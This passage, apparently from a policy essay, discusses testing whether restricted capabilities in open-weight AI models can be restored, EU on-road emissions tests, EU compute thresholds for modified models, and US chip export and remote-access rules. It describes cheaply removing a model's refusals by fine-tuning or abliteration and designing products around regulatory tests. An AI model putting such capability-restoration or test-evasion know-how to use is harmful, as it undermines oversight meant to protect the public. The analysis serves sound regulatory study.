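Restoration routes are endless, and testers can try only those that somebody has thought of, so their result is a lower bound on W. If the result exceeds c*, the product has failed, because the testers have a working example. If it stays below c*, a better method may still exist, so a pass cannot permanently certify that an open-weight model is safe. This limit is a poor reason to test only the product as delivered, because that would miss even the well-known routes.

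Another objection is that every general-purpose tool would fail a worst-case test. Ordinary gaming cards would fail, for example, because a government with billions of dollars could build a dangerous AI system from them. The usual reply is to count only the marginal risk, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did.

Judging releases by their marginal risk creates a problem when many developers do it. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 5 percentage points to what users can already do. Five releases that add 4 points each will raise the capability available to criminals from 20 to 40 percent, and all of them will pass. Wallace and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level. In this example, a fixed limit of 30 percent would have stopped the third release.

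Once existing products exceed the limit, however, the objection succeeds. Suppose a criminal with $5,000 can already complete 36 percent of Kestrel's tasks with an older model. Kestrel would fail the absolute test, but withholding it would leave the criminal able to complete 36 percent of the tasks instead of 40. A government could still use W to learn what attackers can do and which defences it needs, but W would no longer be a good reason to forbid this particular product.

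The safety margin is also a guess, since nobody knows how fast costs will fall, but a tester can check how much the guess matters. If the tester assumes a hobbyist's budget of $2,000 and a two-year life, Kestrel fails whether costs halve every three months, six months or year. It passes only if they take longer than about 18 months to halve. People who disagree about the pace of progress can therefore often agree on the verdict. Choosing no margin is also a guess, and a less plausible one, because it assumes that progress will stop on the day of release.

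When the verdict depends on the margin, it matters which mistake is easier to correct. A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and suggests starting with monitored access. Delay still disadvantages researchers and small companies that need the weights, so a very large margin is not necessarily the cautious choice.

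Publishing the cost of restoring a capability could help people misuse it. A criminal who reads that restoration costs $5,000 may learn that the attempt is worthwhile, and full instructions would save them much of the work. Wallace and colleagues shared only a general description of their training and kept the altered weights private. That is a reasonable compromise for methods that experts already know. If a method is cheap and unknown, the developer should tell the regulator confidentially and delay the release.

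This objection shows that testers should not have to publish everything. It does not justify OpenAI's secrecy about its thresholds, because a threshold reveals nothing about how to restore a capability. Publishing a threshold also would not create the usual problem of products designed to just meet a limit. A developer who designs a model so that W(b) stays below c* has achieved the restriction's purpose, as long as W was tested thoroughly.

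Finally, few outside evaluators can spend millions of dollars on one model, and they can't fine-tune an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. But failures can be cheap to find. A tester could show for $5,000 that Kestrel exceeds its limit. Evaluators can start with the cheapest routes and stop as soon as one exceeds c*.

A pass is more expensive to support than a failure. An evaluator who has spent $10,000 can't credibly claim that a model is safe in the hands of a state. That claim requires a test with resources comparable to a state's, and the party paying is now usually the developer, who wants the model to pass. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by making the developer pay but choosing the evaluators, who would decide which ways of restoring the capability to try. The evaluators would need the unreleased weights, or at least the ability to fine-tune them, and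 more than 14 business days.

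## Checks after release and rules that cover later changes

Even a well-funded test before release cannot cover changes that happen afterwards. Somebody may invent a new fine-tuning method the following year, a buyer may connect another thousand chips to the first thousand, or a data centre may replace a harmless customer with a dangerous one. Regulators can catch some of these changes by testing products while people use them, treating a large modification as a new product, or restricting a use or a whole system instead of a part.

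### On-road emissions tests

The European Union was already planning to test cars on the road when the Volkswagen case became public. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as the laboratory one. A technician fits portable instruments to the exhaust and drives on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, dividing the distance about equally among towns, country roads and motorways. Traffic, hills and weather vary from one drive to the next, so software cannot recognise the test from a fixed pattern of speeds.

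Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the EU multiplies the laboratory limit by a tolerance called the conformity factor. For diesel cars, the laboratory limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) is 80 milligrams per kilometre, which gives these limits on the road:

| Start date for new models | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
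| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The first factor was so generous partly because carmakers needed time to redesign their engines. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it in court, arguing that the European Commission had in effect weakened the limit. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case. The cities' argument had merit, since a factor of 2.1 let carmakers design for 168 milligrams instead of 80.

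Emissions still fell a great deal. Germany's Federal Environment Agency estimated in 2017 that diesels of the newest class, Euro 6, emitted an average of 507 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, more than six times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. ADAC, a German motoring club, later measured roughly three quarters less NOx from diesels approved under the on-road test than from earlier Euro 6 diesels. The laboratory limit did not change, so it cannot explain the drop. But the on-road test probably explains only part of it, because the EU also introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle in September 2017 and carmakers were under close scrutiny after the scandal.

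The test does not cover extreme cold, extreme heat or high mountains, so a carmaker could still design a car to be clean only in the conditions it does cover. Most European driving happens in those conditions, however, so such a car would be clean for most of its life. European authorities also test cars after several years of use, which catches emission controls that wear out.

### Testing AI in use

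For a model that runs on its provider's computers, the nearest equivalent would be an evaluator who opens ordinary customer accounts without identifying them to the provider. Every few months, the evaluator would repeat the worst-case tests with the latest scaffolds and token budgets. The provider could not give the evaluator a more cautious version of the model than other customers get, just as a carmaker cannot prepare a car that an inspector has rented.

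The provider's records of customers' token use and connected tools could supplement these tests. The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission.

Checks after release work less well for models than for cars. A diesel engine emits NOx whenever it runs, so testers can measure its emissions on an ordinary drive. A model reveals a restricted capability only when someone asks for it, and a random sample of conversations would contain very few such requests. The evaluator therefore has to try to elicit the capability as an attacker would, and the result again depends on the evaluator's skill. Reading customers' conversations would find more of the real misuse but would seriously intrude on their privacy.

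Testing is easier in one way when a model's weights can be downloaded, because evaluators need nobody's permission. They could regularly download the most popular altered copies from public repositories and measure what those copies can do. But they would miss copies on private computers, and unlike with cars, the authorities could not order a recall after a bad result. The result could still serve as a warning to defenders and inform the decision about whether to release the next model.

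Chip manufacturers can check some things after a sale. Nvidia is introducing location checks for cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date, and CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Such a check could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is now in Beijing, but not that a developer in Beijing is renting the chip while it stays in Malaysia.

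### When a modified model counts as a new one

A regulator who cannot watch a product continuously can still require a new assessment after a large change. The EU's AI Act does not specify who is responsible once someone fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model. The Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with guidelines, which the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the guidelines, a company takes on a provider's duties only if it makes a "significant change" to a model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The Commission counts a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

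If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

The criterion applies only to parties other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it takes, because the Commission counts it as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer keeps its duties, since it remains the provider throughout and the extra training compute is added to the model's total.

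Take an invented open-weight model, Plover, with 50 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. At six operations per weight per token, its training took

6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations.

A modifier becomes a provider when it uses more than a third of that, or 10^24 operations. The costs below assume the speed DeepSeek reached on its H800s and its price of $2 per chip-hour.

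| Change to Plover | Operations | Share of original training | Computing cost | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens to remove refusals | 3 × 10^18 | 0.0001% | $4 | no |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats | 9 × 10^19 | 0.003% | about $120 | no |
| Training on 100 billion tokens of hacking exercises | 3 × 10^22 | 1% | about $39,000 | no |
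| Adding a scaffold with search and code execution | none | 0% | none for training | no |
| Training on 3.5 trillion tokens of text in other languages | 1.05 × 10^24 | 35% | about $1.35 million | yes |

Only the language training makes someone a provider, and it is probably the least dangerous of the changes. Removing refusals falls below the one-third threshold by a factor of more than 300,000, and abliteration would not count either. Because the threshold applies to each modifier separately, several companies could improve the same model in turn without any of them reaching it.

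The European Commission describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. It would therefore be unfair to judge the criterion as a safeguard against misuse. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. A lower threshold would not solve the problem. To catch the $4 fine-tuning run, the Commission would have to set it at a millionth of the original compute, and nearly everyone who customises a model would then count as a provider.

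It is better to ask whether a change was significant than how much compute it used, because removing a model's refusals can greatly change the risk it poses regardless of the compute involved. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and promises to look for other criteria that are reasonably easy to assess. One option is to retest any published modification that many people download or that its maker advertises as having no refusals. This would require far fewer tests than a lower compute threshold, but it would again miss private copies.

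### The January 2026 rule on chips

American officials have moved further towards regulating use, although they still rely on numbers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews licences for some chips going to China and Macau. The text, in the Federal Register (2026), replaces the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips that meet both of these conditions:

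- Their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000.
- Their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, also named in the rule, qualifies with a TPP of roughly 20,900, less than 1 percent below the cut-off. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

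This makes memory bandwidth a criterion in a published rule, less than a year after IFP had asked for such a limit. A maker could redesign a product by moving some memory away from the chip, then claim that the data arrives over a link. The rule therefore counts all traffic between the chip and its memory that the maker has not already included in the interconnect bandwidth. But the memory limit is high enough that the H20, at 4,000 GB/s, would pass easily. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, although the exporter must report it.

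Meeting the two limits only qualifies an exporter for a review. The exporter must also show, among other things, that the sale will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for military use. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places. It must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

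One condition discourages makers from designing a chip for China alone. The total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total its maker has shipped to American customers. A chip with no American buyers therefore has an export allowance of zero. A maker could offer a slowed-down B200 in both the United States and China, but few Americans would buy it if they could buy the full version. The exporter must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. The rule's summary goes further and limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

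Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample instead of every chip, as long as it chooses the sample itself.

These tests protect well against false data sheets. They protect much less against someone restoring the restricted capability later, because the laboratory measures the chips as they leave the country and is not required to try rewriting software, removing limits or connecting many chips.

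### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. The law firm Wiley traces this to the bureau's 2009 opinion, confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026).

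A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its aim is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cut-off as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. The number of chips needed to exceed it depends on the model:

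| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s would total 72,000,000, six times the cut-off, and the Singaporean subsidiary would make no difference because the rule is based on the ultimate parent. The H20 figure is only for comparison, because the rule covers chips in the bureau's advanced-computing categories and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay outside them. A foreign data centre full of H20s might therefore not need a licence under this rule.

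A Chinese developer just below the cut-off, with 758 H200s running at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, could pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a little under five months. A training run of 10^25 operations would take nearly a year, and one of 10^26 almost ten years. The cut-off therefore makes the largest training runs impractical at a single site, but it still allows the more efficient runs that many capable models now need.

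A developer could respond by renting from several data centres at once. Three with 758 H200s each would provide more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. To prevent this, the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This matters more each year because the largest clusters are outgrowing the power and cooling available at one site (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Training one model across three sites would presumably link them. It is less clear whether they would be linked if the developer trained the model at one site and rented the other two from unrelated companies to generate sample answers or serve users.

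Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. For an honest operator, this is ordinary compliance. But an operator could also split one large Chinese contract among unconnected buildings, each just under the limit. If the customer could easily recombine the work, the arrangement could pass the restriction's test and still provide the restricted capability, as a slowed-down chip can.

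The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts supplying Chinese companies above the cut-off, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence at that point. Data centres that did this before the rule appeared have 90 days to get one, or they face restrictions on future exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Inspecting the chips at the port could not have caught this change, because the chips themselves stay the same.

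However, the bureau has to find out about the change. It requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but that does not show what they are doing with the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The chips that run such a system can also train a language model. A company that made that switch would lose the exemption, but it would know about the switch long before anyone else.

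Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. The higher price shows that this route has become more expensive, but not that smuggling has stopped.

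### Fixed cut-offs or rules based on purpose

Under a fixed cut-off, a company knows before it spends money on a design whether it can sell the product, and it knows exactly how much capability it can leave in. A purpose-based rule might forbid the sale of any chip that would let the buyer train the most advanced models. The company would then have no number to design around, but it would have to predict how officials will judge its product, and it might learn only after years of work that it was wrong.

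In April 2025, the US government suddenly required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which halted shipments and left the company with a $4.5 billion charge. Officials may have been right about the danger, but a company that can lose billions without breaking a rule has less reason to take the published thresholds seriously next time.

The November rule raises a similar problem for past dealings. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. For operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, old contracts may now carry a risk.

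Purpose-based rules also take more work to apply. An inspector can compare a TPP with a cut-off in seconds, but a case-by-case review needs engineers who understand how buyers will use the chip. The bureau expected its January rule to bring about 100 more applications a year and add only 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That number of hours looks low for applications that need supply data, security plans and lists of remote users. Even so, an agency can examine 100 applications from a few large companies, but it could not examine every fine-tuned model that someone uploads to a public repository.

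Discretion lets officials act on what they learn about a product, including ways of restoring the restricted capability that no published criterion covers. It also lets them change their minds for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a trade negotiation. Under the Federal Register text, the bureau can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and a company using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. A company without good connections in Washington has more to fear from such powers than from a numerical limit that applies equally to everyone.

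A sceptic about fixed limits can point to the A800, the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed around successive limits. The sceptic concludes that if every new limit leads to another chip, officials are wasting their time and American companies are losing sales with no benefit in return.

A restriction that developers can get around can still be worth having if it makes the capability more expensive. After the October 2023 rule, a developer needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800, along with more space, more electricity and a larger network. Training was still possible but considerably more expensive.

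The reply is weaker for other uses and other revisions. The H20 was better than the H800 for generating text, so the same revision made one capability more expensive and left buyers well supplied for another. The January rule then removed the added expense for buyers with a licence, who no longer need the extra chips because an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H800. To judge whether a revision was worthwhile, officials have to estimate how much it changed the restoration cost for each restricted use and compare that with the lost sales.

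The A800 and H800 stayed legal for about a year, long enough for Chinese companies to buy them in large numbers, and revising the rules later could not recover those chips. A purpose-based power to stop a particular product would have been most useful during that time. The October 2023 notice procedure gave officials such a power, but only over certain chips, and the H20 was just outside its range.

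It would probably be better to exempt products below a fixed cut-off, set well below the dangerous level, and give everything else a purpose-based review with a deadline. A company could still design a chip to stay under the cut-off, but it would have to give up much more performance to do so. Companies whose products needed review would get an answer within weeks instead of learning the government's view after production had begun. If officials also had to publish their reasons, with trade secrets removed, other companies could learn from the decision without getting a new numerical limit to design around.

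Open-weight models fit this arrangement less well, because a purpose-based review can stop a shipment or a rental contract but cannot withdraw a file that has already been released. Nearly all of the review therefore has to happen before release, and later rules can apply only to people who publish, host or sell access to altered copies.
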